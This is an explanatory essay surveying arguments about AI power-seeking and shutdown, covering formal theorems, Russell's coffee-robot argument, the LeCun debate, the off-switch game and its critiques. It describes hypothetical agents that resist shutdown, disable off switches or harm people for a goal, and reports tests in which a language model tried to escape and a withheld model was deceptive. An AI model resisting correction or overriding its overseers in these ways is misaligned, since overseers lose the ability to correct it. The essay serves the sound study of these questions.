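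An agent may still have a use for a region it is indifferent to. Suppose the paperclip machine has 100 units of energy and its factories need 90. It could use the other 10 to build solar panels on farmland it is indifferent to. The panels would eventually return those 10 units and produce 30 more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan that returns the resources it uses and yields extra a "cheap lunch". They prove that adding one to the agent's other plans never lowers its utility, provided the other plans don't need the resources in the meantime. If the machine can use the extra energy to make more paperclips, it will prefer to build the panels. The farmland is safe only if the machine values leaving it alone, and perhaps not even then, since it might value the extra energy more.

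Like the pi-calculating agent, the agent in this model cooperates only while cooperation serves its goal better than force does. Plentiful resources elsewhere give it no reason to leave nearby resources untouched. Some writers had instead predicted that powerful AI systems would trade with people, or leave them alone because the universe has plenty of resources.

The result depends heavily on the agent's indifference. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that many of these models describe agents with little moral understanding or motivation, and that we need an argument that real systems would be like that. The model also assumes that the agent can work out the results of every plan in advance, so it leaves out risks such as retaliation. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which an agent would take resources, but it doesn't show how often real agents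 would meet those conditions.

### Agents that fall short of the best policy

No trained system finds the best possible policy in a complicated world. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore replace optimality with a weaker condition. They consider any procedure that chooses an outcome based on a setting, such as a utility function. The procedure is retargetable from shutdown to survival if every setting that leads it to choose shutdown can be rearranged into one that leads it to choose survival. If each shutdown setting has n such rearrangements, and no rearrangement is counted twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to shutdown.

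In the door example, an agent that picks the best outcome meets this condition with n = 2. So does an agent that always picks the worst outcome by its own utility function, because shutdown has the lowest number in only two of the six rows. An agent that ignores its utility function and picks a final state at random also avoids shutdown two times in three. The theorem is therefore very general, and the tendency to avoid shutdown comes from the number of outcomes behind the door, not from skill at choosing among them. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always picks shutdown, whatever its setting, because that agent isn't retargetable.

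The result also depends on what the setting ranks. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent starts with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose it will die unless it climbs down at once. If settings rank the five actions themselves, only one in five will keep the agent alive. If they rank what the agent will see much later in the game, most will keep it alive, because it has to survive to see most of those things. The theorem therefore supports Bostrom's conclusion only for agents that choose actions for their consequences.

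Turner and Tadepalli also use the game to suggest why power-seeking might grow with ability. Suppose engineers reward an agent for the items it holds at the end. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards will make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can also find a sword. If it stays in the first room because a key is worth more than a sword, swapping the two values will make it leave to get the sword. Better training methods can direct an agent towards a wider range of outcomes, many of which may require power. Turner and Tadepalli present the step from games to real-world agents as speculation.

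### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for how training narrows an agent's possible goals. They call a goal training-compatible if, in every state the agent visited during training, what it learned to do is the best way to pursue that goal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted this training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

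Suppose the agent faces a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on, and can't reach any state it visited in training. Its training doesn't determine how much it values any of the new states, so if we swap two of their rewards, the resulting goal is still training-compatible. If the agent prefers shutdown, it must give shutdown a high reward. We can swap that reward with the reward of a state the agent can keep returning to. The agent can then collect the high reward repeatedly by carrying on, instead of once by shutting down, so it carries on. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90 per cent when n is nine.

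Krakovna and Kramar say their result requires several simplifying assumptions. The agent must learn a goal, and every goal compatible with its training must be equally likely. There must be a finite number of states and actions, and the agent must care enough about the future for repeated rewards to add up. No reward can be negative, which excludes agents that would shut down to avoid further losses.

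The result depends mainly on the assumption about new states. If training included many examples of shutting down on request, and the agent treated a new request as similar to the old ones, we couldn't rearrange the new rewards so freely. The result improves on counting every possible goal because it excludes goals that don't fit the training data, but it still treats the remaining goals as equally likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the stronger claim that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking, because an agent with such goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour.

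### From avoiding shutdown to domination

Thorstad argues that even if the theorems in the 2021 paper apply to real agents, they don't establish a danger to humanity. That would require showing that many agents would seek so much power that success would permanently disempower people, whereas the theorems concern avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. A machine that avoids shutdown is much more dangerous if it already wants to dominate people, but avoiding shutdown doesn't show that it wants to.

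The paper defines power as anything that puts an agent in a better position to achieve its goals, so showing that an agent would seek power doesn't show that it would disempower people. An agent could seek power in this sense in order to save whales or drink green tea. Keeping options open might require an agent to disempower people who could interfere, but Gallow points out that disempowering them might also close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

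Defenders of the arguments can accept most of this. The theorems directly address the usual objection that people could always switch off a misbehaving machine. To support the claim about resources, defenders can cite Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose agent takes resources from regions it doesn't value whenever doing so helps it achieve its goals on balance. Neither result shows that agents will generally disempower humanity, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking policies would disempower others.

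### Dreamland

Thorstad also objects that the danger would be easy to remove if the counting argument were right. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that the agent will tend to enter. In the door example, replacing shutdown with 98 Dreamland states would make Dreamland the best choice 98 times in 100.

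A defender could accept this conclusion, but then engineers could make agents safe by giving them a Dreamland. Or a defender could say that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike because they are so similar. If it gave them all the same value, and that value and the rewards of the two rooms were independent draws, it would enter Dreamland one time in three, as often as it chose shutdown. But then the number of states an option leads to would no longer determine how likely the agent is to choose it, and Thorstad argues that the original conclusion about shutdown would lose its support too.

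An agent would more plausibly treat the sheep-counting states alike, and this answer preserves part of the danger. A paperclip machine wouldn't go to Dreamland, because counting sheep makes no paperclips, and it would avoid shutdown for the same reason. But that conclusion comes from the machine's goal, which concerns the world outside it, not from the number of states. The defender has to return to Bostrom's argument about what helps with such goals, and the theorem adds little to it.

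The count can also change without any change in the environment. In the formal model, an agent still chooses actions after shutdown, although they have no effect. If each state included a log of all past actions, every useless choice would lengthen the log and lead to a new state. An agent with independent random rewards for each log would then have as much power after shutdown as before. Defenders can reasonably reply that few goals depend on such logs, but this is again an assumption about goals. Tarsney, whose framework is more general, thinks results that rest on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis.

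### Rearranged rewards and trained agents

An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. If it gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state a value of 2 or less, it will shut down, even though it would not if another state had the value of 3 instead. Thorstad suggests that Turner and colleagues must mean that such an agent is lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the rearranged sets of values. He doubts this is true of an agent that can learn values and has had reasonable training.

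As an analogy, he considers his own attitude towards an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. It doesn't follow that a different upbringing could easily have swapped these values. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four numbers, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value. Adding these crimes increases the number of bad rearrangements, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal.

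In his 2024 working paper, Thorstad says that such theorems assume little or nothing about how people design AI systems. They might show that designers need to use some judgement, but we want to know what will happen when designers do.

The defenders' best answer is Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which counts only goals that fit the training. If training leaves open what an agent will value in new situations, it is reasonable to spread probability over the possibilities. Thorstad's reply assumes that training teaches moral values well enough for them to carry over to new situations, which not everyone will accept. His objection still succeeds against any direct inference from "most rearrangements" to "most trained agents", because that inference requires evidence about how training generalises, which counting rearrangements can't supply.

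### Turner's change of mind

In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) concluded from his theorems that, because most agent goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction".

He has since become much more critical of the 2021 paper, which he now thinks wrongly treats reward as what a trained agent will try to get. In most reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that changes the network during training. Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote that this doesn't ensure the agent will keep maximising reward in new situations. An optimal policy for the reward function may therefore be a poor guide to what the trained agent does.

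A critic had earlier told Turner that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and would take unlimited computing power to find, so we could learn little from it about real agents. Turner answered that it is sensible to study a simple case and then ask which differences from reality matter. He later wrote that the critic had been right and that ignoring the point had made his work much less useful. He still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems about agents that plan with their own utility functions, but not about optimal policies for a reward function.

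Turner has added disclaimers to the 2021 paper, though he remains proud of it and considers it well written within its scope. He prefers the 2022 paper for explaining the concern to other machine-learning researchers, because its results don't require optimal policies and have some chance of applying to realistic training. He was still reluctant to publicise it because he worried it would encourage misleading ideas about agents as utility maximisers.

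## Russell's argument from fixed objectives

Russell's argument starts from an objective that people have written down, so it doesn't depend on how many possible goals would lead an agent to seek power. He criticizes the "standard model", his term for designing machines with a fixed objective that people specify completely in advance.

The fixed-objective design takes several forms. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes a problem-solving program that receives a goal and a cost for each action, then searches for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. In reinforcement learning, people supply a reward function instead.

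### Their objectives and ours

Russell thinks the mistake came from applying a sensible definition of human intelligence to machines. On that definition, a person is intelligent to the extent that her actions are likely to achieve her objectives. She generally benefits from achieving them because they are her own, but a machine that achieves its objectives may do people no good. In his lecture slides *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell therefore defines a beneficial machine as one whose actions are likely to achieve *our* objectives.

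An intelligent machine is also beneficial if its objective is exactly what people want, or if it can do very little. In an interview reported in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell gave the example of a laboratory robot that can only move around the building and obey commands such as "go to the lift". People can foresee most of what such a robot might do, so a carelessly worded command does little harm.

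Russell uses the myth of King Midas to illustrate the danger of a fixed objective. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. His wish was clear and was granted exactly, so his food, drink and family turned to gold too. Russell also points out that people in stories who get three wishes use the third to undo the first two. Midas's mistake would have mattered much less if he could have taken back his wish once his food turned to gold.

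In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives a modern version in which a superintelligent system's objective is to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the medical literature and thought of millions of untested compounds. The fastest way to test them is on people, so within weeks it has given everyone alive tumours of different kinds. The objective includes a cure and speed but not the health or consent of the test subjects. A human researcher wouldn't need to be told to consider those, and couldn't carry out the plan anyway.

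### What the objective leaves out

Russell warned in 2014 that an optimiser can push neglected quantities to extreme values. Suppose a factory has ten units of effort to divide between output and clean air, and its managers install a machine whose objective counts only output. Each unit adds one to the machine's score if spent on output and nothing if spent on clean air, so the best plan puts all ten into output. The objective doesn't penalise clean air, but clean air gets no effort because that effort could increase output instead.

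Suppose also that people need both, so that the value of a plan to them is the output multiplied by the clean air:

| Output (the machine's score) | Clean air | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the factory starts with an even split, a weak optimiser that can find only small improvements might move one unit. People would lose 1 out of 25 and might not notice. A stronger optimiser that can redesign the whole factory would move all five, and people would lose everything. Each unit moved adds the same amount to the machine's score, but the successive losses to people are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Experience with the weak optimiser would therefore give little warning of what the strong one would do.

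More capability isn't always worse, even with the wrong objective. If the factory had started with two units of output and eight of clean air, worth 16 to people, the machine's first three changes would have raised that value to 25, and the managers would have had good reason to be pleased with it up to that point.

The result also depends on how the quantities are related. If workers fell ill and output stopped whenever clean air fell below two units, the machine would provide exactly two units. If people valued a unit of output and a unit of clean air equally, every split would be worth the same to them. The example supports Russell's 2014 claim that the neglected quantities *often* go to extremes and that the result *may* be highly undesirable. His 2022 claim that a highly competent machine and an imperfectly specified objective are "all that is needed to assure catastrophe" is too strong,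 because some omissions are harmless.

Russell's main real-world example is social media. A system that selects posts to maximize clicks can learn what people like to click on. According to Russell, it can also change people so that their clicks are easier to predict, and a more capable system would be better at this. He asserts this effect in his slides without measuring it, and its size is an empirical question. But the objective of maximizing clicks clearly gives no weight to leaving people's opinions alone.

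### Fetching the coffee

An incomplete objective would be a smaller problem if people could always stop the machine and correct it. Russell's best-known argument explains why they might not be able to:

1. The robot's objective is to fetch the coffee.
2. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off first.
3. It therefore has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

This is Bostrom's general survival argument applied to a single errand. Russell offers it in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* as a reply to people who suggest leaving self-preservation out of the machine. In the slides, the robot also tasers all the other customers at Starbucks, because a queue can delay the coffee.

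Russell gave a more exact version in a 2019 Facebook discussion, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a Markov decision process in which the agent gets reward only for fetching the coffee. There is some probability, however small, that a human will switch the agent off, and the agent can press a button that switches off the human. The agent's best policy includes pressing it, although nobody gave the agent hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation.

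Russell's argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that the agent's model of the world includes its own shutdown. A robot that follows a fixed route to the kitchen, with no representation of its off switch or the person beside it, can't plan to interfere with either.

The second is that interfering is unlikely to ruin the delivery. Let q be the probability that someone switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and c the probability that interfering ruins the delivery. If interfering removes the risk of shutdown completely, the robot delivers the coffee with probability 1 − c if it interferes and 1 − q if it doesn't, so it interferes only when c is less than q. In Russell's example, the button always works and pressing it never ruins the delivery, so c is 0 and the robot interferes if there is any risk of shutdown.

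The third is that the robot values nothing but coffee. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and harming the human reduces the robot's payoff by h. It presses the button only if q − c is greater than h. If the chance of shutdown is 2 per cent and c is zero, any h above 0.02 will stop it, so a robot that cared about the human even a thirtieth as much as about the coffee would not press the button.

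Russell sometimes makes a stronger claim. He said in a *Vanity Fair* interview that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence, but that isn't true of a machine whose goal is to be switched off.

### The exchange with Yann LeCun

The discussion began with an article in *Scientific American* by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not produce such a drive, any more than horns do.

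Russell's argument is stronger on this point, because his coffee agent disables the human without having any drive to dominate. LeCun replied that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans, which aren't social animals, would also try to dominate. But an animal that lives mostly alone has little to gain from ruling others, so the example fits the instrumental account equally well. LeCun also said that the robot's interest in survival disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a robot whose goal is to deliver one cup, but it doesn't protect anyone before the delivery.

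Zador objected that killing people is a poor way to get coffee. People might retaliate, or might have built robots to protect themselves, and a robot powerful enough to ignore these dangers could instead put a force field around its off switch. In the terms above, he was saying that c is usually larger than q. Russell replied that the button was the best choice in the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could ever switch off was also something to avoid. Both were right, because the argument doesn't predict killing, but Zador's force field would still leave people unable to correct the machine.

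LeCun's main objection was that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be stupid enough to give it such an objective without safeguards. He compared the concern to worrying about cars without brakes. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, similarly asked why anyone would build machines that weren't aligned with human values.

Russell answered that people do so all the time. One of his examples was Google's photo software, which had labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, and a friend as gorillas. Software that minimises the total number of errors treats that mistake as no worse than confusing two breeds of dog. LeCun then said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into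 a system that reached billions of people.

LeCun is right that a safeguard can be simple, since a small penalty for harming the human is enough to stop the coffee robot from pressing the button. However, the penalty covers only the harm somebody anticipated, and the robot could still lock the human out of the room. In the factory, suppose the ten units of effort must also cover clean water, and the value to people is now output, clean air and clean water multiplied together. If the managers notice the smog and require three units for clean air, the machine will put seven into output and none into water, so the plan is still worth nothing to people. Richard Mallah made this objection in the discussion, saying there are too many caveats to add each one to the objective. He also said that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have got it right.

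LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective. He argued that people must be able to update it, as they update laws, and he expected this to be much easier with machines because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. The Facebook case supports him, since the company noticed bad effects and changed the objective, and its software did nothing to prevent the change. Russell replied that the software was probably still optimising some fixed objective, inside a corporation that maximises profit and that people can't switch off.

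The coffee argument gives a reason why updating might fail. Facebook's software had no model of the engineers who were changing it, so the argument's first assumption wasn't met. A system that understood what they were doing and could easily prevent it would have a reason to do so. LeCun himself thought the remaining disagreement was probably about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system with a bad objective that people couldn't modify. Facebook's experience provides little evidence about that risk.

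LeCun also proposed a second machine, built only to neutralise the first. He thought it would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Russell called the idea terrifying but didn't argue against it in detail. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who moderated much of the discussion, took Russell to mean that these guard machines would have weapons and might have bad objectives.

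LeCun suggested that an AI could also set another AI's objectives, and compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to spot them. Bengio pointed out that this doesn't work if the second network stops learning, because the first settles on one kind of output that fools it. An AI supervisor would therefore have to keep improving along with the system it supervised. That may be possible, but LeCun gave no reason to think the supervisor would always succeed.

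LeCun's weakest claim is that existential threats have to be explicitly designed. Russell answered with climate change, which many people regard as an existential or near-existential threat and which nobody set out to cause. On his account, fossil-fuel companies maximised a fixed objective, profit, and outwitted everyone who tried to stop them. Comparing a company to an optimiser is loose, since its staff have many goals and governments can regulate it. But LeCun had already given his own example of a threat nobody designs when he said that failures to control corporations and governments were a more immediate existential threat than AI.

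Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Bengio agreed with LeCun that people have more control over machines than over each other. But he worried that as systems become more powerful, mistakes in their objectives will do more harm and leave less time to react.

### A robot that understands the request

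*Fetch The Coffee!*, an online essay written in response, makes a stronger case for LeCun's side than he did. It distinguishes two robots. The first is like a robot vacuum cleaner with a cup holder. Its programmers decided in advance what counts as fetching coffee, and it might scald someone's ankle but could do little other harm. The second can act on any request in ordinary English, from fetching coffee to curing Alzheimer's disease.

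The second robot has to work out a great deal that nobody told it. The person wants the coffee now, in a cup and within reach. Freezing it to avoid spills isn't acceptable, and neither is downloading a picture of it. According to the essay, it would be odd for a robot to get all of this right and still think the errand a success if someone died along the way, because the same general understanding would have to produce the right answers about the coffee and the wrong answer about the death.

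Two reviewers of *Human Compatible* raised a similar objection in 2019. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in *Nature* that he struggled to see any intelligence in one of Russell's examples, a machine that suffocates humanity while removing acid from the oceans. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in the *New York Times* that general intelligence can't exist without common sense, values and social judgement.

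Commenters on the essay replied that a robot can understand a request without having the objective of doing what the person wants. The second robot's real objective would be something like satisfying requests, and its designers could get that objective wrong too. One commenter imagined the robot politely explaining how it makes coffee while secretly breeding creatures whose requests are very easy to satisfy.

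This reply defends Russell's logic but gives up much of what made his example persuasive. "Fetch the coffee" sounds dangerous because the robot takes it literally, and a robot that understands English wouldn't. The danger would have to come from the more general objective, which is much harder to describe and which perhaps nobody has written down. The essay concludes that the argument depends on subtle questions about language and competence, and that Russell shouldn't call it trivial.

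### What Russell says about current systems

Since late 2024, Russell has pointed to tests of language models as evidence for his view. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) quotes an email in which he called one set of results "the closest I've seen to a smoking gun". Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for safety, had found that OpenAI's o1 model tried to escape in a small percentage of cases when it appeared to face shutdown and had been strongly prompted to achieve its goal at all costs. That prompt comes close to supplying the coffee argument's third assumption, that nothing besides the goal matters. The result therefore suggests that a language model can reason as the coffee robot does, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do without such a prompt.

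Russell has since spoken more bluntly. The notes to a December 2025 interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO list, among his topics, why current systems "already lie and self-preserve" and the myth that people can just pull the plug. A column in The New World quotes him as saying "we do not know how to control these systems". The columnist adds that AI systems "invariably" behave badly in tests that give them a reason to, but Apollo's results contradict this.

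Russell applied the Midas problem to today's AI in October 2026, shortly after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had shown the model to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA reports that he said the fixed-objective design had worked in the laboratory but fails when powerful systems act in the real world, where nobody can specify the objective completely and correctly. He regretted using the word "alignment" for this problem in 2014. People now take it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable, and they imagine that engineers do it once and then leave the machine to run. He proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

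It isn't obvious what a language model's fixed objective is. One candidate is the user's prompt. Walsh and Osborne's *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (2026) considers a badly thought-out prompt that leads an advanced AI to cause a disaster. But a language model has to interpret its prompt, much as the second coffee robot does. The other candidate is the rule that scores the model during training. But as Turner came to stress, training a model with such a rule doesn't ensure that it will pursue a high score.

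In lectures since 2023, Russell has also suggested that language models may pick up human goals, because they learn to imitate text that people wrote to achieve those goals. If so, a model might resist shutdown because it had copied the human wish to survive. It would be just as hard to switch off, but its behaviour wouldn't confirm the coffee argument, which is meant to work without any such wish.

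Russell's political demands have become more specific than his account of the models. In February 2026 he accused technology executives of playing "Russian roulette" with humanity (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). In October he criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development and called instead for governments to certify models before release, as they certify passenger aircraft. He had earlier said in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that developers should have to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people, but acknowledged that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aircraft and hard to define for AI.

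## When would an agent allow itself to be switched off?

Russell's coffee robot interferes with its off switch because being shut down can only stop it from fetching coffee, the one thing it values. A robot that wanted whatever its owner wanted, but was unsure what that was, would have a reason to leave the switch alone, because it could learn something about what the owner wanted from seeing them reach for it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, models this idea mathematically.

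### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot tries to maximize the human's utility.

The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it plans and wait for a decision. Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch. The human's utility depends on both players' moves:

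| Robot's move | Human switches it off | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Waits | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

A perfectly rational human lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative, so waiting is worth U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones. In other words, it is worth max(U, 0). That is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same holds for the averages:

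E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring to the human, and the right side is the value of acting or stopping, whichever is better. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and stopping is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human approves the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Disabling the switch would therefore reduce the robot's expected payoff by 4, which is the average harm the human would have prevented.

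This works only because the human's choice depends on U. Suppose lightning has a 0.3 probability of disabling the robot, regardless of what the action is worth. Waiting in the storm is then worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so the robot does better to act at once. The coffee robot treats its owner much like the lightning, as a hazard unrelated to whether fetching the coffee is a good idea.

### Human error and the robot's confidence

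People make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, she approves a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that thinks the action is probably good will defer only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, it won't defer to someone who errs one time in fifty. If it is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by deferring even to a human who never errs, and it loses by deferring to anyone else.

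Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer to humans. They say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch, because the car has a clear objective and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is meeting it.

They also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. Suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². In the published version of *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the advantage of deferring is

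σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's choices follow U closely. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

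An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that knows almost nothing about what people want can't pick a sensible action to propose, and it becomes less useful as the number of actions it has to choose from grows.

### Learning what people want

The off-switch game is a small part of Russell's alternative to giving machines fixed objectives. In *Human Compatible*, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour.

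The formal version is called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that might explain observed behaviour. In the cooperative version, a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, which gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to watch and ask.

If such a machine ran the polluting factory and the managers complained about smog or shut the plant for a day, it would infer that they probably cared about clean air. Nobody would have to add clean air to its objective, and it would have no reason to stop the managers from showing what they wanted.

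In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) repeats Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will approve with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

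### When the robot has learned enough

A robot that learns from people becomes more certain of what they want, and so has less reason to defer. Suppose it starts out 60 per cent sure that an action is good, then makes observations that are each three times as likely if the action is good as if it is bad. After two observations it is 93 per cent sure, and after three, 98 per cent. If the human errs 5 per cent of the time and the stakes are equal, the robot defers after the second observation but not after the third.

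A robot that has correctly learned what people want, and knows the relevant facts, no longer needs an off switch. But a robot that had misread its observations would be just as confident, and people would need the switch most in that case.

In the game, the robot can learn about U only by letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information about U might disable its switch, learn from one of them and then make its own decision.

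*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which a preference-learning agent is sure to shut down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. The agent must be able to tell what the human values, know everything she has observed and be able to carry out a shutdown, and she must never request one that isn't needed. The agent then shuts down because it can work out that she is right. This guarantee is little help if people want the switch to protect them from an agent that has misunderstood their values.

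### A mistake in the robot's design

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how much damage a single programming error could do. A robot can choose a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct. In one robot in ten, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

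A faulty robot always takes the risky action, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. One time in twenty, the robot is faulty and the action is harmful, so the human loses an average of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 from these cases. She can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so she loses on average whatever instructions she gives.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot is uncertain about the human's preferences and learns from what she does, as Russell recommends. But nothing it could learn would make it stop, because its mistaken reward function makes carrying on look better than stopping, whatever her preferences are.

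Carey then supposes that engineers hard-code the robot to stop when told. The human can now order the safe action and switch the robot off if it does anything else. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. However, if the faulty robot can find a way to avoid the switch, it will. Engineers could give it a large reward for shutting down, but then the working robots would shut down too. They could instead offer exactly the reward the robot would have got by continuing, but then any small benefit from avoiding the switch, such as being able to reuse its parts, would lead the robot to avoid it.

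Carey concludes that a switch meant as a last resort shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. He recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check rigorously, in a system with no incentive to remove it. A defender of Russell's approach could reply that the robot should also be uncertain about its own design. Carey answers that the robot would then have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and no computer could reason through all those possibilities. His example shows that uncertainty about preferences protects people only against mistakes the designers have allowed for, though it doesn't show how common other mistakes would be.

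### Misleading answers and wrong starting beliefs

Neth argues that a robot might not defer even if its design contains no such error. Suppose Rob is more confident about the hotel, and thinks its value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But Rob might mishear Alice, or she might hide what she thinks or deceive herself. If the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better not to ask.

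Whether Rob should overrule someone whose answers are unreliable depends on how reasonable its starting beliefs are. Suppose Alice's answers are misleading 5 per cent of the time. If Rob starts with the original range of −40 to 60, asking is worth 16.7 and booking without asking is worth 10, so it asks. If it wrongly starts with the range −10 to 90, it books without asking. Russell wanted to spare designers from having to write down human preferences correctly, but Neth points out that choosing the right starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard.

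He also questions whether AI agents would always want to learn. The theorem that free information never makes an agent worse off on average assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. In complicated situations, following that rule exactly takes too much computing, so real agents could only approximate it. Designers might also want an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an agent can have reason to avoid information that might mislead it.

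Neth accepts that a robot might still defer in nearly all cases. He objects to Russell's phrase "provably beneficial AI" because a proof that covers only ideal agents and perfectly clear human signals is of little use for predicting how real ones behave, and the proof fails under weaker assumptions. He adds that a single failure to defer could be disastrous if the robot's action can't be undone. One of Russell's examples is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

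### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. Russell is again a co-author. In their main example, a robot helps a human delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The robot has code that is equally likely to suit either version, and only the robot knows which. These are the values of running the code:

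| Operating system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

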